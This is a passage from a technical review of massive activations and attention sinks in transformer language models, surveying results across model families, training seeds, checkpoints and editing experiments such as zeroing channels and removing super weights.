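| LLaMA2 | Present | 2,622 (7B), 1,264 (13B), over 15,000 (70B) | Layer 2 (7B), 4 (13B), 9 (70B) | A different class for each size |
| LLaMA3 | Present | – | – | First, with almost any token (8B) |
| Mistral | Present | 7,100 (Mixtral-8x7B) | Layer 2 (Mistral-7B) | First, delimiters and weak words |
| Qwen2.5 | Present | – | Layers 4 and 5 (7B), 5 (14B) | First, with almost any token |
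| Qwen3 | Present | – | Layer 7 (8B and 14B) | First, with almost any token |
| Gemma and Gemma 2 | Only with the marker | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 | Present | Over 65,000 | Rises with depth | Includes content words (4B and 12B) |
| OLMo | Present | – | – | – |
| OLMo 2 | Absent | None | None | None |

A common 16-bit number format cannot represent values above about 65,000, so Owen and colleagues had to run the Gemma 3 models in 32 bits.

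### Attention sinks across families

Gu and colleagues applied their sink ratio, the share of heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average, to released models from several families. They also varied the input and compared base models with their chat versions:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated | Chat version, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
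| GPT2-XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% | – |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0% | 88.34% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0% | 92.88% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 91.69% | – | – | 90.94% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0% | 98.85% |

In LLaMA3-8B, all but about ten of the 1,024 heads pass the threshold. Gu and colleagues found that a similar share of heads passed on all 17 kinds of text in the Pile, a public training dataset. Chat tuning changes this share little except in Mistral-7B, where it falls by nine percentage points.

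Of the four models, only GPT2-XL keeps its attention sink when the text is a single token repeated. Unlike the other three, it adds a learned position vector to each token, so the copies are not identical.

Gu and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT families, from 14 million to tens of billions of parameters. Even the smallest models had sinks, so sinks are not a side effect of large size, at least in this range. Larger models tended to have stronger sinks only in Pythia.

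### Position or the special marker

The first token can attend only to itself, because no token comes before it. In many models it is also always the same token, the beginning-of-sequence marker. Researchers disagree on which of these two properties creates the sink.

The best evidence that position matters is a test by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who put every token in the vocabulary in first position and counted how many produced a massive activation there. Later tokens cannot influence the first one, so the test covers every way a text could begin.

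| Model | Vocabulary | Items that trigger a massive activation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 31,887 | 99.65% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 32,000 | 31,889 | 99.65% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,256 | 127,956 | 99.77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 152,064 | 149,587 | 98.40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 152,064 | 149,645 | 98.40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 151,936 | 151,830 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 151,936 | 151,824 | 99.93% |

The same tokens rarely trigger one later in a text. Most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their input vectors are still close to their random initial values, so the model has hardly learned these tokens. In these seven models, then, practically any token triggers one when it comes first.

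Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* by measuring attention on 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. For each position, they took the head that attends to it most and averaged the attention it receives from that head at that position and all later ones. A score of 1 means that the head attends to nothing else from those positions.

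They then moved the marker from the first position to position 8, counting from zero, and the sink appeared there, with a score of 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral-7B. When they replaced the marker with a random uncommon token, the score at the first position in Llama-3.2-1B was below 0.05. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the sink follows the token rather than the position. Qwen2.5-3B adds no marker, yet its first token scores 1.00, which they explain as a fallback when no earlier token can serve as the sink.

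Their numbers support a weaker claim. When they moved the marker in Llama-3.2-1B, the ordinary token now in first position still scored 0.59, so position still mattered. That also makes the score below 0.05 puzzling, because there was no marker to draw attention away from the random token. In Mistral-7B, the first position scored only 0.27 with the marker in its usual place, and the paper gives the score for a random token as "below 0.40", so these figures do not show that removing the marker weakened the sink. The 0.27 is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Gu and colleagues that 97% of heads in Mistral-7B exceed 0.3, although the two teams used texts of different lengths.

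The two studies also had no models in common, and one measured massive activations while the other measured attention. Their results are compatible if being first is usually enough for a token to become a sink in Llama and Qwen, while the marker can create a sink at any position. Position cannot fully explain the results, however, because Owen and colleagues found that an ordinary first token produces no massive activation in the first two Gemma generations. In one training experiment, the sink also formed on an inserted end-of-text token.

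How developers prepare training text may account for some of these differences. Gu and colleagues describe a common method that joins all documents into one long sequence and cuts it into equal pieces, so a piece can begin in the middle of a sentence. Almost every token therefore appears in first position at some point during training, which doesn't happen when every piece starts with the beginning-of-sequence marker.

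A first token that becomes a sink because of its position can still pass on information about its identity. Ruscio and colleagues ran 300 prompts that differed only in their first token through Qwen2.5-3B and examined what attention heads passed on to a much later position. In one head of layer 5, the identity of the first token explained 91% of the variation along the output's main direction. In another head of the same layer, it explained 17%. Most of the 20 heads they tried gave no usable result.

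### Beyond text-only transformers

Mixture-of-experts models replace the feed-forward block with many smaller blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. One such model, Mixtral-8x7B, has massive activations and attention sinks like other models. Su and colleagues report in their survey that a handful of experts produce the extreme values. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing three of 6,144 experts ruins the model's performance, and sink tokens go mainly to experts that produce extreme values.

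Multimodal models, which process images along with text, have attention sinks in both. Su and colleagues report that the image sinks are mostly background patches and, like text sinks, have massive activations in specific channels.

Massive activations recur less consistently in pure vision transformers. Sun and colleagues found them in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2 but not in the large version of MAE, which has one channel, number 927, with large values at every patch. All three models have broadly the same architecture, so training probably matters. In CLIP and DINOv2, the massive activations start much later than in language models, at layer 13 of 24 in CLIP, and the patches that carry them change from image to image. A variant of DINOv2 has four extra learned tokens, called registers, and its largest version has massive activations in only one of them.

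Su and colleagues also count diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise step by step, among the architectures with sinks. There is much less evidence on language models that generate text by diffusion, and neither Sun and colleagues nor Owen and colleagues tested any. The same is true of state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. A pure state-space model has no attention weights, so it cannot have an attention sink in the usual sense, though it could have massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that hybrid models that combine state-space and attention layers rely less on sinks, but they did not measure any such model.

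### Why 25 models are not 25 trials

Released models have much in common, so finding massive activations in many of them is weaker evidence that language models tend to develop them than finding them in as many independently designed models would be. Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out that nearly all major models predict the next token with a decoder-only, pre-norm transformer, and that Llama's design strongly influenced Qwen and Mistral. Most developers also use the same optimiser, AdamW, and overlapping collections of web text. The surveys therefore show that one popular recipe reliably produces massive activations and sinks, but they provide much less evidence about models built in other ways.

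The surveys also cover fewer training runs than models. Of the 25 models in the 2024 survey, 12 come from Meta and five are chat versions of others on the list. If Mixtral started from Mistral's weights, as their shared channel suggests, the list represents at most 19 separate pretraining runs, from six developers. All three surveys of massive activations and the sink study by Gu and colleagues include LLaMA2-7B, and their agreement about it counts as one observation, as with BERT-base. Most developers release only one run of each model, so surveys cannot measure variation between seeds.

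A model that breaks the pattern is more informative than another Llama-like model that fits it. But these exceptions don't establish a cause, because models such as Gemma and OLMo 2 differ from the others in several ways at once.

The choice of models in a survey will also matter more over time, because some developers now design their models to avoid attention sinks. Su and colleagues list several recent examples. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, which lets a head reduce its output to almost nothing. GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have a learned term that absorbs spare attention, and LongCat-Flash adds a training penalty to suppress both sinks and massive activations. A survey of these models could give quite different results from one of LLaMA2 and its contemporaries.

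The surveys include no closed models. Measuring massive activations or attention sinks requires access to the residual stream or the attention weights, and commercial services normally return only text. Outside researchers therefore cannot check whether the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have either.

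## Repeated training runs and checkpoints

Training the same model again with a different seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, directly tests which features depend on chance. Surveys of released models cannot separate chance from the effects of a developer's training recipe. McClendon and colleagues compared three runs of a 410-million-parameter model and found massive activations in all three, but never in the same channels. Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, show when a channel becomes extreme and whether it stays that way.

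### Ten runs at each size

Most of the repeated runs come from one public collection, *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It adds nine training runs to the original one for each of five small Pythia models, which have 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each of the ten runs per size lasts 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints.

All runs use the same code, training settings and documents. The seed changes both the initial weights and the order in which the software shuffles documents before cutting them into training sequences. Comparing two runs therefore doesn't show which of these changes is responsible for a difference between them.

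The "outliers" in the paper's full title are unusual training runs, not channels. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged two, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, because their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average and their training loss had sudden spikes. Otherwise, runs of the same size reach similar accuracy. They agree less on individual test questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Runs with similar overall performance can therefore differ considerably in their details, and the same is true of massive activations.

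### Different channels in every run

McClendon and colleagues took the original Pythia-410m and two of the repeats and listed the three largest channels at the sink token. They did the same for two runs of their own 51-million-parameter model:

| Model | Seed | Three largest channels at the sink token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | Original | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410m | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
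| 51M model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51M model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

No two of the three Pythia runs share a channel. Pythia-410m has 1,024 channels, so if each run drew its three channels at random, there would be no overlap about 97% of the time. The lack of overlap rules out the possibility that the architecture reserves particular channels for this purpose, but three runs are too few to detect a mild preference for some channels over others.

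Channel 399 is among the three largest channels in both runs of the 51M model. Two random sets of three from the model's 512 channels would overlap less than 2% of the time, so the match is somewhat surprising. It probably means little, though, because the largest channels form a continuum with no clear gap below the third, so the cutoff at three is arbitrary.

McClendon and colleagues report that the number of channels that carry the sink also varies with the seed, from one to three, as do the layer where they first appear and the position of the sink token. Of the five levels of replication, existence carried over to every run they compared, while depth, token and channel did not. The choice of text does not explain the differences between runs, because the top three channels stayed the same across ten unrelated passages.

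It is still unclear whether the initial weights or the order of the data determines which channels become extreme, but an experiment by Puccetti and colleagues suggests that both matter. They trained three BERT-medium models from the same initial weights. The two trained on similar text shared their most damaging channel, while the one trained on altered text had a different one.

### The same checkpoint measured by different groups

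Two groups that measure the same checkpoint file should find the same channels. Without this control, disagreement between seeds could be measurement error.

Two papers agree on the massive activation channels in the original Pythia-410m. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) studied the mathematics of attention patterns in three models and listed the massive activation channels in each. Its list for Pythia-410m is 130, 357 and 966, the same three that McClendon and colleagues report. The odds of such a match by chance are about 1 in 178 million. Luo and colleagues likewise agreed with Kovaleva and colleagues on RoBERTa-base.

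The check is incomplete for GPT-2. Li lists channels 138, 378 and 447 for its smallest version. Five years earlier, *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that three channels in the same model dominate cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In the second-to-last layer, these channels accounted for 81% of the average similarity between random pairs of tokens. But the paper's text gives a channel number only for another model, XLNet (channel 667). The two papers agree on how many channels stand out in GPT-2, and it is unconfirmed whether they are the same ones.

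### Why channel numbers do not carry over

A channel's number is only a label. Suppose that someone takes a finished model and swaps channels 357 and 12 everywhere: in the token vectors, in every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, and in the normalisation gains. In general, if $P$ is a matrix that reorders the channels, the changes are

$$h' = Ph, \qquad W'_{\text{in}} = W_{\text{in}}P^{\top}, \qquad W'_{\text{out}} = PW_{\text{out}}, \qquad g' = Pg$$

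Reordering a vector leaves its root mean square unchanged, so the normalised vector is reordered in the same way. Each block then undoes the reordering when it reads the stream, because $W_{\text{in}}P^{\top}Ph = W_{\text{in}}h$. The new model gives the same output for every text, but its massive activation is now in channel 12.

Training does not favour any label either. Standard initialisation draws every channel's weights from the same distribution, and AdamW, the usual optimiser, applies the same rule to each, so before training starts all channels are equally likely to become extreme. Unrelated models do sometimes match, almost certainly by coincidence. Channel 308 is on the list for both BERT-base and the 51M model, and channel 378 is on the list for both GPT-2 and two of the BERT-medium models.

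This argument explains why the numbers differ between runs, but it doesn't explain why large values concentrate in single channels at all. The same reasoning applies to rotations, which mix channels instead of reordering them. For a rotation $Q$,

$$\mathrm{RMS}(Qh) = \mathrm{RMS}(h)$$

so a model with RMSNorm also gives the same output after someone rotates its residual stream, provided that the gains are first merged into the matrices that follow. (LayerNorm, which Pythia uses, also subtracts the average over channels. This restricts the choice of rotations but leaves plenty.) A suitable rotation of LLaMA2-7B would spread its largest activation, 2,622, over all 4,096 channels at about 41 each. The rotated model would predict text equally well, yet this activation would no longer come near the threshold of 100.

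The architecture also allows the spread-out version, so something in training must favour individual channels. McClendon and colleagues side with an earlier explanation by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, who ruled out LayerNorm and rounding errors as the cause and pointed to Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based. Adam scales the updates for each coordinate separately, so rotating the model changes how it trains, even though the rotated network computes the same outputs.

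### When the channels settle

In the original Pythia-410m, the three channels that end up largest have been the three largest since about step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training. The order of the lower-ranked channels is less settled. The ranking of channels at step 8,000 correlates at only 0.5 to 0.7 with the final ranking, and a channel that was fourth for a while later shrank greatly. In the 51M model, the largest channel changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207, which remained the largest from about step 5,000 of 40,000.

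Li studied 13 checkpoints of Pythia-410m to see when attention sinks take over, using an indirect measure. If the same attention pattern is applied repeatedly, all tokens eventually converge to the first token, but the differences between them can grow for a while beforehand. Li calculated how much temporary growth each head allows and compared it with the growth after shuffling the attention weights within each row. Heads with a strong sink allow much less growth than their shuffled versions, and Li calls this reduction damping.

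Damping is absent up to step 512 and reaches half its final strength at around step 4,000, when the top three channels also settle. In 202 of the 213 strongly damped heads, the attention sink formed before the damping or together with it. In a smaller model, Pythia-160m, damping reached half its final strength at around step 2,000. The sink formed before or together with the damping in 15 of that model's 19 heads (79%), below the 90% Li had set in advance as the threshold for success.

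The two sets of measurements give the following timeline for Pythia-410m. "Gap" is the largest ratio between neighbouring values when the channels at the sink token are sorted by size. A gap near 1 means the values fall off smoothly, and a large gap means a few channels have much larger values than the rest.

| Step | State of the model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | No damping beyond chance | Li |
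| 1,000 | Gap close to 1 | McClendon and colleagues |
| About 4,000 | Final top three already in the lead | McClendon and colleagues |
| About 4,000 | Damping at half its final strength | Li |
| About 10,000 | Ratio of largest value to median mostly settled | McClendon and colleagues |
| 16,000 | Top three hold 55% of the sink token's squared norm | McClendon and colleagues |
| 143,000 | Top three hold 99%, gap of about 17 | McClendon and colleagues |

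Step 4,000 falls in a period of rapid learning. According to van der Wal and colleagues, Pythia models start to answer better than chance at about step 1,000, and the first main learning phase lasts until about step 10,000. The timing does not show that sinks help the model learn, because many other things change in the same period.

The exact step is also specific to Pythia's training recipe. Gu and colleagues found that the appearance of a sink during training depends on the optimisation and the data. Outliers emerged much later in the BERT-medium that Kovaleva and colleagues trained, though steps are hard to compare between recipes because the amount of text per step can differ.

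Once a channel leads, training appears to keep it there. McClendon and colleagues zeroed the weights that write to the leading channel of their 51M model, then resumed training for 200 to 300 steps. Training rebuilt the channel more strongly than it rebuilt a random channel with weights of similar overall size. This result fits poorly with one of their conclusions, that a sink will re-form on other channels if someone suppresses the current ones, "as the seed experiments confirm". The seed experiments involved no suppression, so they show only that other channels could have taken the role from the start.

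### From many large channels to three

The top three channels are the largest from step 4,000 onward, but other channels are also large at first. At step 16,000 the top three account for 55% of the sink token's squared norm, the sum of the squares of all its channel values. Over the rest of training the other large channels shrink one after another, and the top three's share rises to 99%. By then the normalised vector has essentially three non-zero entries, much as in LLaMA2-7B.

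The top three channels gain about 2.9 times as much as the others lose, so their growth is not simply a transfer from the others. The token's overall size also changes, peaking and then declining. McClendon and colleagues attribute the rise and peak to a balance between the optimiser's updates and weight decay. They could not determine why some large channels survive and others shrink. How strongly training maintains a channel does not distinguish the two groups, and the number of survivors in the repeated 70M and 160M runs was unrelated to the total attention on the sink.

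Short training runs show little of this process. The 51M model saw about 2 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, and its eight largest channels all faded at a similar rate, keeping 78% to 89% of their peak values. Massive activations are a separate group in a fully trained Pythia, but the 51M model alone would suggest that they are the top end of a continuum.

The surviving channels can partly replace each other. McClendon and colleagues took the step-16,000 checkpoint of Pythia-410m, set one of the three channels to zero throughout the network and measured how much attention the first token received, averaged over all heads and layers. This attention fell by 0.004 to 0.015, depending on the channel. When they zeroed all three, it fell by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Removing random channels made almost no difference. An experiment that removes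 only the largest channel can therefore badly underestimate the group's combined effect.

This test used a single text of 256 tokens. In a similar test on eight texts, Li fixed the same three channels at zero or at their typical values in the finished Pythia-410m, and average attention to the first token instead rose from 0.640 to 0.713. If the sink depended on these channels, fixing them should have reduced attention more than it did at step 16,000, because by the end of training they account for nearly all of the first token's squared norm.

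The results may differ because the sink relies on the three channels early in training and on something else later, or because the texts were different. Neither group ran its test on the other's checkpoint, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The channels clearly matter for something, however, because the model's prediction loss rose from 3.4 to 9.2 when Li fixed them, whereas fixing random channels raised it by at most 0.18.

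### A growth curve for each layer

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues studied nine Pythia sizes, but only one training run of each. They tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median in every layer throughout training. No layer has massive activations before training starts. In the middle layers, the ratio rises quickly at first, then more and more slowly until training ends. In the first few layers and the last one or two, it peaks within the first 60,000 steps and then declines.

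A single formula with five adjustable parameters describes both shapes:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\lambda x_t}\log(x_t) + K, \qquad x_t = \gamma t + t_0$$

Here $t$ is the training step. $A$ sets the height of the curve, $\gamma$ stretches it in time, $t_0$ shifts it, and $\lambda$ controls how fast it decays towards its final level, $K$. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, only the logarithm matters and the curve keeps climbing, as in the middle layers. At a peak the slope is zero, which requires $\lambda x_t \log(x_t) = 1$. Solving for $t$ gives

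$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{e^{W(1/\lambda)} - t_0}{\gamma}$$

where $W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $w e^{w}$.

The curve, fitted separately to each of the 188 layers, accounts for 98.4% of the variation on average. The figure ranges from 93.1% in the smallest model to 99.6% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. McClendon and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, later fitted the same curve to one layer of their 51-million-parameter model, where it accounted for 99.9% of the variation.

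The formula describes the data well, but this is weaker evidence of predictability than the paper suggests. Each fit adjusts five numbers after the fact to match a few dozen points that already form a smooth line. The formula also implies that the ratio in the middle layers will eventually peak and fall, but in most of these layers that would happen after step 143,000, and there are no later checkpoints to test it.

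A real prediction would start from the model's design. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues trained standard machine-learning methods to predict the five parameters from design features such as depth, width and number of heads. The best method explained 85% of the variation in $K$ and 66% in $\lambda$ on layers held back for testing. For $\gamma$, which strongly affects when the peak comes, it explained less than 6%, hardly better than guessing the average.

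Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues conclude that model design governs massive activations and that developers could control them through design choices. But with only one run per size, the effects of design can't be distinguished from those of the random seed. Many design features also increase together from one Pythia model to the next, so their separate effects are hard to identify. The paper also suggests that the timing of massive activations may depend on the order of the training data. The ten runs per size in PolyPythias could be used to test the role of design, because a parameter that depends on design should barely change between runs of the same model.

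### How few seeds, and how small the models

In one experiment, whether a strong sink formed at all seemed to depend on the seed. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained a model with about one million parameters three times to find a value hidden in an artificial sequence of 96 symbols while predicting each next symbol. They measured sink mass, the average share of attention that later tokens give to the first.

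The three runs scored 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.044 at this length, so the sink's score was roughly ten times the even share in the strongest run and only double it in the weakest.

This result deserves little weight. Training lasted 1,500 steps, about a hundredth of a Pythia run, and the models barely learned the task. They found the right value 32% of the time, while picking one of the four values in the sequence at random would succeed 25% of the time. The weakest run may have stopped before its sink developed. Rizwan and colleagues sensibly conclude from the spread that a difference between two architectures is meaningful only if it exceeds the difference between seeds. In their experiment, adding a gate to the attention output lowered average sink mass from 0.316 to 0.261, a comparison they call inconclusive.

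The seed comparisons for next-token models are few, and all involve models much smaller than those in the surveys:

| Model | Parameters | Seeds compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizwan and colleagues' baseline | About 1 million | 3 | Sink mass | 0.089 to 0.455 |
| McClendon and colleagues' model | 51 million | 2 | Top three channels | One shared |
| Pythia-410m | 410 million | 3 | Top three channels | None shared |

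LLaMA2-7B is about 17 times larger than the largest of these models. The BERT studies add a few retrained models, but with a different architecture and training task.

More runs are available than researchers have used for this purpose. McClendon and colleagues' channel comparison covers three of the ten Pythia-410m runs. It leaves out the two runs with loss spikes, which might show whether an unstable run develops different outliers. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel proposed testing the MultiBERTs, 25 BERT-base models that differ only in their seeds, to find out whether dominant channels are an accident of some models or necessary for good performance. Van der Wal and colleagues also list ten GPT-2 runs in two sizes. The best match for the surveyed models would be ten Llama-2-7B models that another team trained from different seeds, but their checkpoints are not public.

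## Experiments that edit a trained model

To test whether a trained model uses the massive activations and sinks found in it, researchers change a value, a token or a weight and compare the model's predictions before and after. Replacing massive activations with their average values hardly changes the predictions of any language model tested this way, but setting them to zero ruins some models and barely affects others.

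### Zero or the average

Sun and colleagues edited LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B only at the layer where massive activations first appear. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles (WikiText), web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), and average accuracy on five tasks that the models attempted without examples.

| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
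| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| | Set to zero | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| | Set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| | Set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

"Infinite" presumably means the number was too large for the software to represent. Random guessing would score about 40% on these five tasks, so setting a handful of numbers to zero leaves both models no better than guessing.

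Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as constant biases. A bias is the term $b$ in a layer that computes $y = Wx + b$, and it stays the same for every input $x$. Replacing the massive activations with their averages from other texts removes any information they carry about the current text, yet the models predict just as well. But the models collapse when these activations are set to zero, so they still need large values in those places.

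Replacing an activation with its mean is a mild edit, however. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation has a standard deviation of only 5.5% of its mean, so the edit usually changes it very little. The test shows that the activation's natural variation doesn't matter, which is weaker evidence than showing that the model needs this particular constant.

Zeroing the massive activations, by contrast, makes every other channel of that token many times larger after RMSNorm. The collapse could therefore come partly from these larger channels. Sun and colleagues also zeroed an equal number of median-sized activations and saw no loss in performance, but this is a weak control because changing 0.2 to zero is a far smaller edit than changing 2,622 to zero.

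The same pattern appears in the vision transformer CLIP, where zeroing the two largest activations lowers accuracy considerably but setting them to their average values does not. Sun and colleagues ran a stronger version of the second test on DINOv2 with registers, the extra learned tokens that store its massive activations. They replaced all the registers' values, at every layer, with averages over 10,000 images, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in each of four model sizes.

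### Models that survive zeroing

Owen and colleagues made both edits in the 17 language models in which they had found massive activations, with the beginning-of-sequence marker included. The average edit hardly changed perplexity in any of them. Zeroing had very different effects on WikiText:

| Effect of zeroing | Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
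| | Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| | OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| | Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| | Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Moderate harm | Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Little or no harm | GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| | Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |
| | OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| | Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
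| | Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| | Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| | Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |

The collapse of LLaMA2-7B therefore replicates, but the GPT-2, Phi and OPT models show no comparable collapse. Size does not predict the outcome. In Gemma 3, the 4B model degrades much more than either the 1B or the 12B. All six models that collapse have a gated feed-forward block, but so do four of the eight that are almost unaffected: Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4.

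Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator that separates the groups. They report a weak tendency for zeroing to do more harm when massive activations appear abruptly, stay constant through the middle layers and vanish abruptly. Gemma-7B is an exception, because its activations spike in the last layer.

The method may partly explain this tendency. In LLaMA2-7B, an edit at the layer where massive activations appear removes them from most of the network. In Phi-2, OPT and Falcon-2-11B, where they grow more gradually, later blocks could add large values again after the edit. The edit may do little harm in these models because it does not remove the massive activations for long.

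### Fixing whole channels at every layer

Li held the three largest channels fixed in Pythia-410m, GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B. This edit is stronger than zeroing at one layer because it covers every token and every layer boundary, which prevents later blocks from rebuilding the values.

| Model | Attention to first token, before | After | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
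| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

When three random channels were fixed instead, the loss rose by at most 0.18. In Llama-3-8B, attention to the first token stayed the same to three decimal places.

All three models depend heavily on these channels. Li's edit raises GPT-2's perplexity from about 45 to about 4,000, whereas Owen and colleagues found that zeroing only the massive activations had almost no effect on GPT-2. The difference could arise because Li repeated the edit at every layer, or because Li fixed the channels at all tokens. If the channels also carry useful information at ordinary tokens, Li's edit destroys that too, and editing random channels does not fully control for this.

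In Llama-3-8B, the edit removes the sink, and attention to the first token falls to about 0.04, which is what an even spread over 128 tokens would give. The lost attention spreads over many tokens rather than moving to one new sink. Before the edit, attention is about as concentrated as if each token divided it equally among four others, and afterwards among about 47. Attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changes. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, the sink remains after the edit, so the rise in loss must come from something else that these channels do.

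Li also compared where massive activations and attention sinks start within each network. In GPT-2, the largest jump in the first token's activations comes two layers before the largest jump in attention to that token. It comes one layer before in Pythia-410m and at the same depth in Llama-3-8B. A layer can't affect the layers before it, so this order counts against the hypothesis that massive activations are a by-product of the attention sink.

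Li attributes the different effects on the sink to architecture. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm and encodes position by rotating the whole of each query and key vector. GPT-2 and Pythia-410m use LayerNorm, and their position encodings differ from Llama's and from each other. Three models are too few to establish this explanation, since Llama-3-8B is also about 20 times larger than Pythia-410m and was trained on different data. The test also used only eight texts. Removing the same three channels together from an earlier Pythia-410m checkpoint did weaken its sink.

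### Dropping the first tokens

One can also remove the sink token itself. A model that generates text keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory. But Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that perplexity rises sharply as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. Keeping just a few of them prevents most of the damage:

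| Model | Tokens in cache | No first tokens kept | First one kept | First four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 2,048 | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 2,048 | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 2,048 | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

The softmax explains how losing one uninformative token can do so much harm. Attention weights must sum to one, so removing the first token makes all the others larger:

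$$A'_{i,j} = \frac{A_{i,j}}{1 - A_{i,1}}$$

If a head gives the first token 90% of its attention, every other token suddenly counts ten times as much.

Xiao and colleagues then tested whether the content of the first tokens matters. In Llama-2-13B, with a cache of 1,024 tokens, perplexity on a book was 5,158 without the first four tokens and 5.40 with them. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60. Only the first token has massive activations in this model. In LLaMA2-7B, the first line break in a text can have them too, so line breaks would be a poor neutral replacement there.

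Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Xiao and colleagues tried a slower method that also discards old tokens but reprocesses the recent ones for each prediction. It performs about as well as keeping the first four tokens, even though the opening of the text is gone. The oldest remaining token now comes first and can presumably become the sink. It cannot do so in an ordinary cache, because its stored keys and values were computed when it was a later token. The models therefore need a token that they processed as the first one.

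Removing the first tokens raises perplexity in all four families, from 1.5-fold in Falcon-7B to 350-fold in Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B is also the only model that clearly benefits from keeping more than one of them. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models use several initial tokens as sinks when their training sequences don't all begin with the same token. This leaves open why the other three models recover with only one.

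### Removing a single weight

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ruined Llama-7B, the predecessor of LLaMA2-7B, by setting one weight to zero. They call such a weight a super weight. It is in the down projection of an early feed-forward block and writes to a channel with a massive activation. For comparison, they removed the 7,000 largest other weights, including some larger than the super weight.

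| Edit to Llama-7B | Average accuracy, seven tasks | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other weights removed | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, massive activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

Removing the super weight reduces the massive activation by 75%. Restoring the activation recovers only about 43% of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the reduced activation is not the only cause of the collapse. The 43% figure may be too high, because two of the seven scores after restoration match the original model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tasks, the recovery is about 31%. The super weight also affects its channel at other tokens, which may account for some of the remaining loss.

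Yu and colleagues found super weights in several model families, usually no more than three per model and at most six. Those in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B write to channels 2533, 4743 and 2070 respectively. Sun and colleagues, who started from activations rather than weights, had already identified all three as massive activation channels.

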